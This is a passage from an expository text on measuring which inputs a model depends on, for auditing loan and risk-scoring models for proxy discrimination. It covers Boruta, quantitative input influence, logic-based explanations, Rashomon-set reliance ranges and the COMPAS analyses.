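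Redundancy does much less harm with the standard forest. *Boruta for those in a hurry* (Kursa, 2026) demonstrates this by adding an exact copy of the outcome, the species, to a set of iris flower measurements. The copy makes every other feature redundant, but Boruta still confirmed all four flower measurements as well as the copy, and it rejected four shuffled columns.

Other variants are designed to run faster. In his 2014 comparison, Kursa replaced the random forest with random ferns, a simplified kind of tree with randomly chosen splits. This made Boruta 20 to 200 times faster and left the share of consistent genes about the same. Li, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Novel GPU Boruta algorithms for feature selection from high-dimensional data*, ran the forest on a graphics processor and tested two versions against the original. One uses permutation importance, and the other adds up how much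 each feature's splits improve the trees. They generated 10,000 records with 50 features, ten of which determined the outcome. The original and the permutation version selected exactly those ten, but the version based on splits missed one with a small effect.

Li and colleagues next ran an experiment closer to an audit. They overwrote five useless columns with blends, each a weighted sum of two important and two useless features plus a little noise. The original Boruta again found the ten important features. It also selected four of the five blends and X47, one of the ten useless features used in them. Li and colleagues count these extra selections as errors, but they are weakly relevant under John and colleagues' definitions. A blend carries information about the important features in it, and anyone who knows X47 can subtract its share from the blend to estimate those features more accurately.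 By that standard, Boruta's mistakes were leaving out the fifth blend and the other nine features mixed into the blends as useless. The permutation version took under four minutes instead of 21 but found only two of the blends, so it did worse for an auditor's purposes.

Li and colleagues also replaced 99% of the values of one important feature with a constant. Neither the original nor the two new versions selected that feature. A lender might have a similar column, such as one that records a disability benefit and is blank for nearly everyone. A model could still use that column against the few applicants who have an entry.

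On a CT scan dataset with 385 features, the original selected 146, the two new versions selected 122 and 123, and BorutaShap, which uses Shapley values as its score, selected 172. Models trained on the four lists were almost equally accurate. Nobody knows the correct list, but the spread shows how much the choice of score can affect the result.

Sinha and colleagues' method, NABFS, can use models other than a forest, and it compares features with a few columns of random noise instead of shadows. It trains a model on many resamples of the records and tests whether each feature tends to score higher than the best noise column. They prove that adding noise columns can lower but never raise both the risk of a false positive and the chance of finding a real feature. They report that NABFS beat Boruta on simulated and real data. However, they set out to test whether a feature is related to the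 outcome on its own, and by that criterion both coin flips in the exclusive-or example are useless.

### Choosing a target for an audit

Boruta trains its own forests without inspecting the lender's model. It lists the inputs relevant to whichever column the user enters as the outcome. An auditor's three main choices are repayment, the output of the lender's model, and membership of the protected group. Suppose the lender has deployed model A, which outputs x1, and the table contains income, x1 and x2. For simplicity, suppose also that income is unrelated to neighbourhood and group. With enough data and no errors, Boruta would give these lists.

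| Target | Question it answers | Confirmed features |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Which features carry information about who repays? | income, x1, x2 |
| Model A's output | Which features carry information about the score applicants receive? | x1, x2 |
| Group membership | Which features carry information about who belongs to the group? | x1, x2 |

Using repayment as the target matches most published uses of Boruta, and it suits a developer who wants to know which features a future model could use. It gives little information about the model in use. The list includes income even though Model A ignores it. The list would also omit any feature that a badly built model uses but that is unrelated to repayment.

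Using the model's score as the target, instead of repayment, ties the list more closely to the lender's decision. The auditor needs only the records and each applicant's score, not the model itself. If the lender switched to a model based on income alone, the list would change to income, and the absence of x1 and x2 would be evidence that neighbourhood no longer affects the score. Signals are also easier to detect in the score than in repayment, because the score is an exact function of the model's inputs, while repayment depends on many things that no column records.

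But x2 is on the list, and model A never uses it. Replacing the random forest with a better algorithm would not fix this, because models A, B and C give the same output on every record the lender holds, so an auditor working from those records has the same table whichever model is deployed. Less perfect stand-ins also belong on the list. If applicants' preferred language varies with neighbourhood, for example, a language column carries information about model A's output. To find out which column the model uses, the auditor needs artificial records. These can also reveal inputs that Boruta misses. If a model outputs x1 − x2, Boruta cannot detect either input, because the two columns cancel out on every real record.

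Boruta can search for possible proxies if its target is group membership. This requires data on who belongs to the group, which lenders often don't have. The resulting list includes features that reveal the group only in combination, if the forest can detect the combination. It also includes features that the current model ignores but the lender's next model might use. The list doesn't show whether a feature affects the decision, because a feature can reveal group membership without influencing anyone's score. It also doesn't show how accurately a feature reveals the group, which tests of proxy capacity measure.

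An auditor can run Boruta twice, once with the model's output as the target and once with group membership, and first investigate the features selected in both runs. In the example these are x1 and x2. Even a feature selected in both runs may be one the model never uses.

### How a large group of copies can go missing

Boruta handles one redundant copy well, but many copies weaken each other's scores. Shuffling x2 reduces accuracy less in trees that also use x1, and with 20 copies, the trees split on each one less often. In an experiment in *Random Forests* (2008), a paper on importance scores, adding 20 features, each correlated at 0.9 with the most important one, cut the highest score in the group to about a third of its previous value.

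A strong signal can survive that, but a weak one may score below the best shadow. More copies also mean more shadows, and the best of many shadows tends to score higher than the best of a few. Boruta can then reject an entire group of proxies, even though a method that keeps one feature per group would have reported one. Boruta can also split a group, because rejection is permanent. Copies that score badly in the early rounds drop out, and the remaining copies gain their share of the credit and may be confirmed. The auditor's list would then contain only some of the copies, with nothing to indicate that any are missing.

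The number of features available to each tree is one of two settings that affect the risk. Pfannschmidt and Hammer trained forests on 17 features, ten of them redundant with one another. When every tree could use all the features, one redundant feature received most of the importance that the ten could have shared. When each tree received a random tenth of the features, importance was spread more evenly, and Boruta selected all 15 relevant features and neither of the irrelevant ones. *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023) likewise found, in a simulation based on gene data, that Boruta was most sensitive when each split considered a tenth of the features.

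The number of trees matters even more. A feature's Z score comes only from the trees that use it, so the score is unreliable when few trees do. Kursa and Rudnicki ran Boruta on the activity of 3,051 genes in 38 leukaemia patients. With the default 500 trees it confirmed 82 genes, and with 100,000 trees it confirmed 261. The extra genes were probably not just noise, because when Kursa and Rudnicki added 1,000 shuffled genes to the table, Boruta confirmed none of them in any of 15 repetitions, however many trees it used. If the longer list is right, the default run missed more than two thirds of the relevant genes.

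An auditor who already suspects which columns are related can also test them as a group. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026), a study of criteria for funding researchers, does this with a version of Boruta that shuffles whole blocks of related features and compares each block with noise. If x1 and all its copies were in one block, their importance would no longer be split among them. But the method doesn't identify which columns in the block matter, and the block would still omit any copy that nobody had recognised.

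## The view that dependence is a fact about the trained function

On this view, a model depends on an input only if changing that input changes the output. When the target is model A's output, Boruta lists x2, although changing x2 never alters that output. That list is wrong for someone who was refused a loan, or a regulator looking into the refusal, because they want to know what the deployed model does with an applicant's details.

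In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick describe a case where it matters legally which of two correlated inputs a program uses. A moving company uses a program to help decide whom to hire. The program receives each applicant's sex and ability to lift heavy weights, which correlate with each other and with the decisions. If the program uses lifting ability, the company may be able to plead business necessity, a defence in US discrimination law that is not available in the same way if the program uses sex. Correlations can't show which input the program uses, so somebody has to change one input, keep the other fixed, and run the program again. This requires full control of the inputs and being able to see the outputs, but not access to the program's code.

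### The causal argument for changing inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this test by separating a person's true features from the numbers entered into the model. The two normally match, but the model would accept other numbers too. Their argument relies on only one causal fact, that the entered numbers cause the output. It doesn't matter whether income affects where people live or the reverse, because the question is only about the model.

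For a model f with three inputs, the average output Y after someone sets the first input to x1 is

E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = E[f(x1, X2, X3)],

where "do" marks an intervention and the average on the right runs over X2 and X3 as they occur in the whole population. The intervention breaks their link with X1 but keeps their link with each other. The average output among people who happen to have X1 = x1 is a different quantity. Those people may also have unusual values of X2 and X3, so the average mixes the influence of all three inputs.

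The first example that Janzing and colleagues give is model A with inputs of 0 and 1. Half of the records have ones in both columns, and half have zeros. The average output is therefore 1/2. Among the records with x2 = 1, the average is 1, so x2 seems to matter. But if someone sets x2 to 1 in every record and leaves x1 alone, the average stays at 1/2. (Shapley values inherit the difference: for a record of ones, x2 gets a credit of 1/4 by the first calculation and zero by the second.)

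The argument shows how to determine what would happen to the output if an input changed, but not that an auditor should be asking that question. Someone who wants to know which columns the lender could use to rebuild the same score still needs x2 on the list.

### Quantitative Input Influence

Datta and colleagues turned the test into a family of measures. The auditor first chooses a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of women the program approves. The influence of input i on Q is

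ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X−iUi),

where X is a random record and X−iUi is the same record after a random redraw of input i, as in the test of Nilsson and colleagues. In their moving-company example, the program approves 20% of women. When the analyst replaces every woman's recorded sex with a random value, the number of women approved stays the same. When the analyst does this with lifting ability instead, women's hiring rises by 20%. The program therefore goes by lifting ability.

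Other choices of Q measure other effects of an input. For a single applicant, a suitable choice gives the probability that input i is pivotal, meaning that a fresh value of it would change the decision. The average of this probability over all records is above zero exactly when the classifier uses the input by that same test. Q can also be the gap between a protected group's approval rate and everyone else's. An input with a high influence on that gap is a proxy and helps cause the gap.

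A test that changes one input at a time can miss inputs that are copies of each other. Suppose a lender's table has three identical columns, x1, x2 and x3, each 1 for a high-scoring neighbourhood and 0 for a low-scoring one. A fourth column, x4, records whether the applicant applied online. The model approves an applicant if x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 2. Every real applicant has three ones or three zeros in the first three columns, so changing one of them never changes the decision. All four inputs therefore have zero measured influence on every quantity of interest, including the gap between groups, although neighbourhood alone decides who gets a loan.

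For such cases Datta and colleagues also measure the joint influence of a set of inputs. If half of the applicants live in high-scoring neighbourhoods and the auditor copies x1 and x2 together from another randomly chosen applicant, the decision changes half the time. An input's marginal influence is the amount by which adding it to a set changes the set's influence. Here adding x2 to the set {x1} raises the probability of a changed decision from 0 to 1/2. Because an input can belong to many sets, Datta and colleagues average its marginal influence over them, for example with the Shapley value. It is hard to know which sets to try, because a table with 500 inputs has more than 120,000 pairs and a model's output may change only when more than two inputs are changed together.

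### Finding a used input by repeated halving

An auditor who only wants to know which inputs the model uses can avoid most of that search. The auditor needs only two records, a and b, for which the model gives different outputs. The records can come from two real applicants.

1. Take half of the inputs in which a and b differ, and change them in a to b's values. Run the model on this mixed record.
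2. If its output differs from a's, let the mixed record replace b. Otherwise, let it replace a.
3. Repeat until the two records differ in a single input.

After each round, the two records still have different outputs but differ in about half as many inputs. The search ends when they differ in only one input, which shows that the model uses that input. If the original records differ in d inputs, the search takes log2(d) queries, rounded up, so 500 inputs take nine queries. The result is exact for any deterministic model, however the columns correlate.

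In the table with three copies, *a* can be an online applicant from a high-scoring neighbourhood and *b* can be an offline applicant from a low-scoring one.

| Query | Mixed record (x1, x2, x3, x4) | Output | Inputs in which the pair still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a = (1, 1, 1, 1) and b = (0, 0, 0, 0) | approve, reject | x1, x2, x3, x4 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | reject | x1, x2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | approve | x2 |

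The last pair, (0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), proves that the model uses x2, even though no single change to a real record could reveal this.

To find another input, the auditor needs a new pair of records that have the same value of x2 but different outputs. One way is to take a record, keep its x2, and replace its other values with another record's. Here (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0) are such a pair, and halving the remaining three inputs takes at most two queries. If the search finds x3, the auditor next needs a pair that agrees on both x2 and x3. With x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, x1 decides the outcome, so the search finds x1. No such pair exists with both at 1, because the model then approves everyone.

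Finding 20 used inputs among 500 by halving takes at most 180 queries. Finding the starting pairs can take many more, because the auditor may have to try many settings of the inputs already on the list, and ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 settings. Once all three copies are on the list, no starting pair exists, but an auditor who can only run the model cannot tell whether that is so or the search has just missed one. The number of failed tries needed to rule out a further input depends on how rarely that input matters.

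### Explanations that logic can prove

If the auditor can inspect the model itself, an algorithm can sometimes prove that an input makes no difference. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, work with a single record v and its output c. They look for sets of features S that guarantee this output, which means that for every possible record x,

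if xi = vi for every feature i in S, then f(x) = c.

An abductive explanation is a set that meets this condition and stops meeting it if any member is removed. One can find such a set by starting with all the features and trying to drop each in turn. Take the model that approves if x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 2, and the record in which all four inputs are 1. We can drop x4, and then x3, because x1 and x2 already add up to 2. We can't then drop x1 or x2, so {x1, x2} is an abductive explanation.

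A single explanation can therefore omit a copy, just as the smallest sufficient set of features does. The same procedure would return {x1, x3} or {x2, x3} if it went through the features in a different order. Huang and colleagues therefore consider all the explanations together, calling a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one and necessary if it belongs to every one. In the example, x1, x2 and x3 are relevant, no feature is necessary, and x4 is irrelevant.

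Relevance to a prediction depends on one model and one record, so it would be the same whether or not borrowers repaid their loans. John and colleagues instead defined relevance to the outcome, which depends on the data.

A feature is necessary for a record if some change to its value would change the output while all the other features keep the record's values. This check misses the three copies, because none of them is necessary on any real record.

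In the global sense of "uses", a model uses exactly those inputs that are relevant to its prediction for at least one possible record. Suppose a feature belongs to an explanation of the output c for record v. The other members alone do not guarantee c, so some record matches v on them but gets a different output. If that record is given v's value of the feature, it matches v on the whole explanation and its output becomes c. Only that feature changed, so the model uses it. Conversely, if changing a feature alone changes the output at some record, the feature is necessary there, and therefore relevant.

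Checking one record isn't enough to find every input a model uses. Another model in the paper outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, if x1 and x4 are both 1, or if x3 and x4 are both 1. For the record (0, 1, 0, 0), the output is 0 and the explanations are {x1, x3} and {x1, x4}, so x1 is necessary and x2 is irrelevant for that record. But the model uses x2 elsewhere, since it outputs 1 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and 0 for (1, 0, 0, 0).

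### How hard the proofs are

Deciding whether a feature is relevant to a prediction can require searching many sets of features, and the difficulty depends on the type of model. Huang and colleagues prove or collect the following results.

| Type of model | Difficulty of deciding relevance to a prediction |
|---|---|
| Decision trees | polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes classifiers, decision graphs | in NP |
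| Monotonic classifiers, d-DNNF circuits | NP-complete |
| Decision lists and sets, random forests, boosted trees, neural networks | in Σ2P |
| Rules in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of "and" conditions) | Σ2P-hard |

Polynomial time means the computing time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the model. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to a problem in NP, but nobody knows a fast way to solve the hardest of these problems, called NP-complete. Σ2P is one level higher, where even checking an answer can require solving a hard problem. The entries marked "in" are upper limits, so the problem could be easier for some of those models.

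In a monotonic classifier, raising an input never lowers the predicted class. Huang and colleagues use this property to test whether a set of features guarantees the output with two runs of the model, instead of checking every combination of the other features' values. The algorithm fixes the features in the set at the record's values and sets all the others first to their lowest possible values and then to their highest. If both runs give the same class, so does every combination in between. A logic solver proposes sets that include the feature under study and rules out the ones that fail. In the example above, the set {x1} fails because the two runs give different classes. The set {x1, x2} passes but fails once x1 is no longer fixed, so x1 is relevant. For x4, the solver eventually runs out of sets, which proves that x4 is irrelevant to that prediction.

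They timed this algorithm on a laptop with deep lattice networks, a kind of neural network built to be monotonic, trained on five public data sets. Across 200 queries per data set, the average time ranged from 1.4 to 8.3 seconds, and the slowest query took 40 seconds. Running the network accounted for at least 97% of the time. They timed a separate method on logic circuits with 183 to 513 features, using 100 queries for each of 11 circuits. No circuit averaged more than 23 seconds per query, but one query took nearly 16 minutes. Between 85% and 100% of the features they asked about were relevant.

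These times are practical for an audit of a few hundred decisions, but neither experiment included random forests, boosted trees or ordinary neural networks, which a lender is more likely to have. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) report that polynomial-time algorithms now exist for finding one explanation in several families of models, and that logical encodings exist for some of the harder families. Finding one explanation is easier than finding every relevant feature. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check only a sample of records instead of all possible ones, which is fast but gives up the guarantee.

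They describe a second way to find the relevant features, using contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose change can alter the output. For the record of four ones, the contrastive explanations are {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, because the model rejects the applicant only after two of the copies change. A feature belongs to some contrastive explanation exactly when it belongs to some abductive one, so an auditor can list whichever kind is easier to compute. For decision trees, an algorithm can find all the contrastive explanations in polynomial time. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) build on this to score each feature by how many output-changing records it excludes when it is held fixed. These scores can also be computed in polynomial time for decision trees.

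Abductive explanations can also be too long for people to use. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shortens them by requiring only that the output stay the same with a probability above some threshold. Finding the smallest such set of inputs is extremely hard for models written as logic circuits, but for decision trees, solving a slightly weaker version of the problem takes polynomial time. An auditor has reason to be wary of the shorter sets because an input that matters for only a few applicants is the first to drop out.

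### Records that cannot occur

No applicant has x1 = 7 and x2 = 3. The halving search and abductive explanations both rely on such records, and a lender could object that the model's output on them affects nobody. The training data had no examples of them, so that output may be an accident.

The distinction between features and inputs partly answers this objection. No real applicant could have these numbers, but the model accepts them, so they are legitimate evidence about which column the program reads. The objection is stronger if the dispute is over how the lender treats people, because models A, B and C all give the same result for any real applicant.

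Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study explanations that respect known constraints, such as that men cannot be pregnant. The simplest approach is to require a set of features to guarantee the output only for records that satisfy the constraints. Explanations can then include inputs that the model ignores. In an example adapted from theirs, an insurer's model accepts anyone who is not pregnant and never reads the applicant's sex. Under the original definition, a man's acceptance has one explanation, "not pregnant". Under the restricted definition, "male" is also an explanation, because the model accepts every man who satisfies the constraint.

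There can be many such additions. In another of their examples, a model reads only the last of n yes-or-no features, and a constraint makes this feature 1 exactly when at least n/2 (rounded down) of the other features are 1. With 21 features, a record of all ones has 184,757 explanations under the restricted definition, and all but one consist entirely of features the model never reads.

Their remedy is to discard an explanation if another one guarantees the same output for every possible record the first covers and for others too. "Not pregnant" covers all men and most women, while "male" covers only the men, so "male" is discarded. In the example with 21 features, only the explanation that names the last feature remains. The remaining explanations describe the function more accurately, but an auditor would have to notice separately that the insurer refuses only women.

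The remedy makes the computation harder. Checking whether a set that guarantees the output is also one of these broadest explanations is Π2P-complete, and Π2P is as hard a class as Σ2P. Cooper and Amgoud therefore offer versions that examine only a sample of records. With m records and n features, finding an explanation takes time at most proportional to m²n². But with a small sample, the explanations can omit an input that the model uses. In their example, a model outputs 1 if f1 and f2 are both 1 or if f3 and f4 are both 1, and the sample has six records, in which f1 = 1 never occurs with f2 = 0. For the record of all ones, the sample yields the explanations {f1} and {f3, f4}, which leave out f2 even though the model uses it.

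Exact copies remain a problem even with unlimited computing time. If the constraint is that x1 always equals x2, then "x1 = 7" and "x2 = 7" cover the same applicants, and neither is broader. For model A, the remedy keeps both, including the column that the model does not use. Cooper and Amgoud also define a stricter version that keeps only one explanation from each group of equivalent ones. It may keep either one, so the auditor's report on model A could list x2 and omit x1.

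## The view that dependence belongs to all equally good models

A lender that trains a model on two identical columns may get model A, B or C, and nothing in the data favours any of them. The result can depend on the random numbers that the training software draws, so a test of the deployed function may be out of date as soon as the lender retrains. On the view in this section, the choice between the copies is an accident of training, and the auditor should instead ask for the most and the least that a good model could rely on each input.

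The statistician Leo Breiman called it the "Rashomon effect" when many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a 1950 Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici based a measure of importance on this effect.

### Model reliance and its range

The analyst first chooses a class of models F, a reference model and a margin ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected error is at most ε above that of the reference model:

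R(ε) = {f in F : e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(f_ref) + ε}.

The reference can be a rule already in use, and the class can mix several kinds of model, such as all linear models and all small decision trees.

Model reliance is permutation importance written as a ratio,

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f),

where e_switch is the error when the feature's value comes from another, randomly chosen record. A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the error. (If the original error is zero, the analyst has to use the difference instead.) Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set. The relevance bounds of Göpfert and colleagues apply a similar idea to the weights of linear classifiers.

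To work out the range for the lender, suppose that repayment is a number equal to the neighbourhood score plus random error, where the score has a variance of 4 and the random error a variance of 2. The lender considers every model of the form w1·x1 + w2·x2 without negative weights, and measures squared error. The best models are those whose weights add up to 1, and each has a squared error of 2, the lowest possible. Shuffling x1 adds 8·w1² to that, so the reliance on x1 is 1 + 4·w1². With a margin of zero, the results are as follows.

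| Model | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 | Reliance on x1 and x2, shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: x1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B: x2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C: (x1 + x2) / 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Range over all the best models | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 to 5 |

The two ends of a range can combine in four ways.

- If both ends are low, no good model relies much on the input, and the lender can drop it at little cost.
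- If both are high, every good model relies on it.
- If the lowest value is low and the highest is high, good models can use the input or do without it. This is the mark of a replaceable input.
- A high lowest value with a low highest one is impossible.

Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, give real examples from logistic regression models that predict whether drivers will accept a coffee-shop coupon. The importance of whether the person never drinks coffee ranges from 1.19 to 1.31 across good models, so every good model relies on it. The range for sunny weather is 1.00 to 1.00. The range for whether the coupon expires within a day is 1.00 to 1.06, so a good model may rely on it slightly or not at all.

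Good models can drop either of the lender's two columns, but not both, because they need the information the columns share. An auditor who examined the columns only separately would miss this dependence. Shuffling them together reveals it, but the auditor still has to guess which columns to group.

Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which swaps x1 only between records with the same x2. It never creates an impossible record, but it cannot find copies. If x1 always equals x2, the swap changes nothing, and every model gets a reliance of 1 on both columns.

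### The COMPAS study

COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its formula is secret, but its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to these scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS must depend on race or on proxies for it. Dong and Rudin object that another model might fit the scores just as well without using race.

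Fisher and colleagues therefore asked how much any good model of the COMPAS score could rely on race and sex. They used records of 3,373 defendants and a flexible class of non-linear models. They fitted a reference model to 500 of the records, set the margin at 10% of its cross-validated error, and used the other 2,873 to compute the ranges.

| | Race and sex | Age, prior convictions and whether the charge is a felony |
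|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Range over the good models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| Range with a 95% allowance for sampling error | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex raises a good model's error by at most 56%, and some good models don't depend on either. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score, and a smaller one than the other three variables.

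This conclusion about COMPAS itself needs a further assumption, because COMPAS may not belong to the class of models they studied. They assume that the class contains a good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. Nobody can check this without access to COMPAS. They tested a similar assumption in simulations, using linear models to estimate how much an increasingly curved relationship relied on each of two correlated features. The estimated ranges were reliable up to moderate curvature and failed beyond it. More data generally made the failures worse, because the ranges narrowed around the wrong values.

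The split between the two groups of variables matters more for an audit. For some crimes, arrest rates differ more between racial groups than offending rates do, so prior convictions can act as a proxy for race, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. Any racial information that reaches the score through a defendant's record counts towards the right-hand column of the table, so the 56% is not an upper limit on how much racial information COMPAS uses.

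### How to compute the range

A Rashomon set can contain infinitely many models, so nobody can check them one by one. Fisher and colleagues turn the search for the lowest reliance into a series of training problems. For a chosen number γ, they find the smallest value h that any model in the class can reach on

γ·e_orig(f) + e_switch(f).

Every model then has a shuffled error of at least h − γ·e_orig(f). Dividing by e_orig(f) shows that if h is not negative, every model with an error of at most T satisfies

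MR(f) ≥ h/T − γ.

Trying different values of γ tightens the bound. In the lender's case γ = 0 is enough. Model B has the smallest shuffled error, h = 2, and the error limit T is also 2, so the bound is 1, which model B attains.

When γ is zero or more, each step is no harder than ordinary training on a larger, weighted table, which contains the real records and every record made by giving one person another person's x1. The highest reliance is harder to find, because the search has to reward a large shuffled error instead of penalising it. For linear models with squared error, both ends are easy to compute, and the reliance of a single model follows from its coefficients β and the covariances in the data:

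MR(f) = 1 + 2·β1·[Cov(Y, X1) − Σ βk·Cov(Xk, X1)] / e_orig(f),

where the sum runs over the other features. For model C this gives 1 + 2 × 0.5 × (4 − 2) / 2 = 2, as in the table above. The formula extends to additive models, which transform each feature before adding them up. For neural networks, Fisher and colleagues leave the computation as an open problem.

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists every near-best small decision tree for a table of yes-or-no features. It scores a tree by its share of misclassified records plus a penalty for each leaf, and keeps every tree within a chosen percentage of the best score. With ten features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than 9 × 10^20 possible trees. TreeFARMS therefore builds trees piece by piece and abandons a partial tree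 if it would miss the cut-off even with perfect predictions in its unfinished parts. It can abandon more partial trees when records with identical features have different outcomes, because any tree must misclassify some of those records.

Enumeration suits redundant inputs well. A tree that splits on x1 has a twin that splits on x2, with the same errors and the same number of leaves, so the penalty for leaves removes neither and the list contains both. But the twins also enlarge the set. On one version of the COMPAS data, with a margin of 15%, Xin and colleagues found 10^12 trees. That is too many to store in memory, so they provide a way to draw trees from the set at random.

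Models that cannot be enumerated can also be sampled. For logistic regression, Dong and Rudin draw random coefficients around those of the best model and discard the draws whose error is too high. They fit an ellipsoid to the rest, draw again from a slightly larger one, and repeat until its shape settles. Each sampled model's dependence on an input lies within the true range, but the sample can miss the extremes, including the highest value, which matters most to an auditor.

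### Variable importance clouds

A range describes one input at a time, so it can't show that two inputs can replace each other. The lender's columns both have a range of 1 to 5, but two inputs that good models always use together could have the same ranges. Dong and Rudin record each good model's reliance on all the inputs as a single point, and call the set of points a variable importance cloud. For the lender, if the first coordinate is reliance on x1, model A is (5, 1), model C is (2, 2) and model B is (1, 5). These points lie on a downward-sloping curve because a model that relies less on one column must rely more on the other.

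They computed clouds for 7,214 Broward County defendants, this time predicting whether the person reoffended within two years. Some good logistic regression models didn't rely on race. The highest reliance on prior criminal history was about 1.13, and on race about 1.05. In models with nearly the highest reliance on race, reliance on criminal history was only 1.025 to 1.075. The edge of the cloud sloped slightly downwards, so a model near the edge that relied less on criminal history had to rely more on race to stay as accurate. There was no such trade-off between age and criminal history.

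This pattern suggests that deleting proxies one at a time is risky, because removing criminal history could make the next model rely more on race. It is weaker evidence than the lender's curve because the slope was slight. Two inputs can also trade off in this way without carrying the same information, if a model can lose either one, but not both, and stay within the error margin.

### Ranges that change with the sample

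Rashomon sets can vary greatly between samples. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, resampled a simulated table of 124 records 500 times. The number of good decision trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. Reliance on one relevant feature, measured as a difference where zero means no reliance, ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. Whether an analyst called the feature optional or essential would have depended on which of these resamples they had.

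Their remedy is to average over the resamples. For each one, they find all the good models and calculate the share whose reliance on feature j is at most k. The Rashomon Importance Distribution is the average of these shares:

RID_j(k) = average over resamples of (good models with reliance on j of at most k) / (all good models).

An analyst can find, for example, the probability that a good model relies on the feature at all. The number of resamples needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the size of the table. With 738 resamples, the estimate for any given k is within 0.05 of the value that unlimited resampling would give, with 95% confidence.

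Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems with known answers. It and four of the other methods separated relevant from irrelevant features perfectly. The researchers then calculated an interval for each feature from one data set and checked whether it contained the true function's reliance on that feature in 500 new data sets. Only their method both separated the features perfectly and produced intervals that contained the true value about 95% of the time. Its intervals also overlapped more from one data set to the next. On the three problems with noise, the median overlap was 0.69 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance and for clouds.

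In a study of gene activity in HIV-infected cells, the feature most likely to matter was a little-studied gene, LINC00486. Averaged over the resamples, 78.4% of good models relied on it. But in 96.2% of the resamples, the range of reliance included zero, so at least one good model lost no accuracy when Donnelly and colleagues shuffled the gene's values. Good models could therefore probably do without the gene, although Donnelly and colleagues describe the 78.4% figure as strong evidence that they need it.

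Averaging across models can hide proxies from an auditor. Suppose every good model is a tree with a single split on the neighbourhood. Half of the trees use x1 and half use x2, so x1 has a 50% probability of mattering. With 20 copies, the probability for each falls to 5%, and a ranking by this probability would put them all near the bottom. The highest value in the range doesn't fall in this way, because one tree that relies on a copy is enough to set it. An auditor looking for proxies should therefore keep the highest value from each resample, and use the distribution only to judge how typical such reliance is.

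### How far the range depends on the analyst

The class of models affects the result, sometimes drastically. If the lender allows negative weights, the model 101·x1 − 100·x2 joins the set, because it equals x1 on every real record. Its reliance on x1 is 40,805, and larger weights raise the figure without limit. Reliance on either of two identical columns unrelated to repayment can also grow without limit, because a good model can include any multiple of their difference. A high upper end therefore does not prove that an input carries information about the outcome. Limiting the weights prevents this, but the result then depends partly on the limits. In the COMPAS study, no model in the class, good or bad, could have had a reliance above 3.61, the upper end of the range, so COMPAS itself may rely more on age and criminal history than the range suggests.

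The choice of model class also affects the importance of inputs in real data. When Dong and Rudin switched from logistic regression to decision trees in their reoffending study, gender became more important than age. Part of the change may come from the error measure, which they changed at the same time.

The margin determines whether imperfect proxies appear. Suppose the lender's table also has a language score, equal to the neighbourhood score plus noise with a variance of 1. With a margin of zero, no good model uses the language score, so the lowest and highest reliance on it are both 1. With a margin of 10%, the highest reliance rises to about 1.8. But a wide margin can make a necessary input look optional. If leaving out income raises the error by 5%, a 10% margin admits models without income, and the lowest reliance on income falls to 1.

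Supporters can answer that every audit depends on choices like these, and that a Rashomon set at least requires the analyst to state them. The analyst can set the margin to the loss of accuracy the lender would accept. Fisher and colleagues also point out that the range doesn't depend on which algorithm fits the model, so it is less sensitive to one analyst's decisions than a single model's importance scores.

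A harder objection is that the range does not describe the deployed model. Model B never uses x1, but a refused applicant cannot learn that from a range of 1 to 5. Anyone who can run the model would do better to test it directly. Defenders of the view can reply that the range covers models nobody can run, including the lender's next one, and that the same set of equally good models is the natural place to look for a less discriminatory alternative.

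The range can also sometimes answer a question about a secret model. Suppose the lender discloses only that its model is linear in x1 and x2 and that its error is within 10% of the best possible. Every such model has a reliance of at least 3.8 on the two columns together, whatever the signs of its weights. The auditor then knows, without querying the model, that the lender's decisions depend heavily on neighbourhood, but not through which column. The bound doesn't apply if the model is less accurate or isn't linear in x1 and x2.

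## The view that what counts is the protected information reaching the decision

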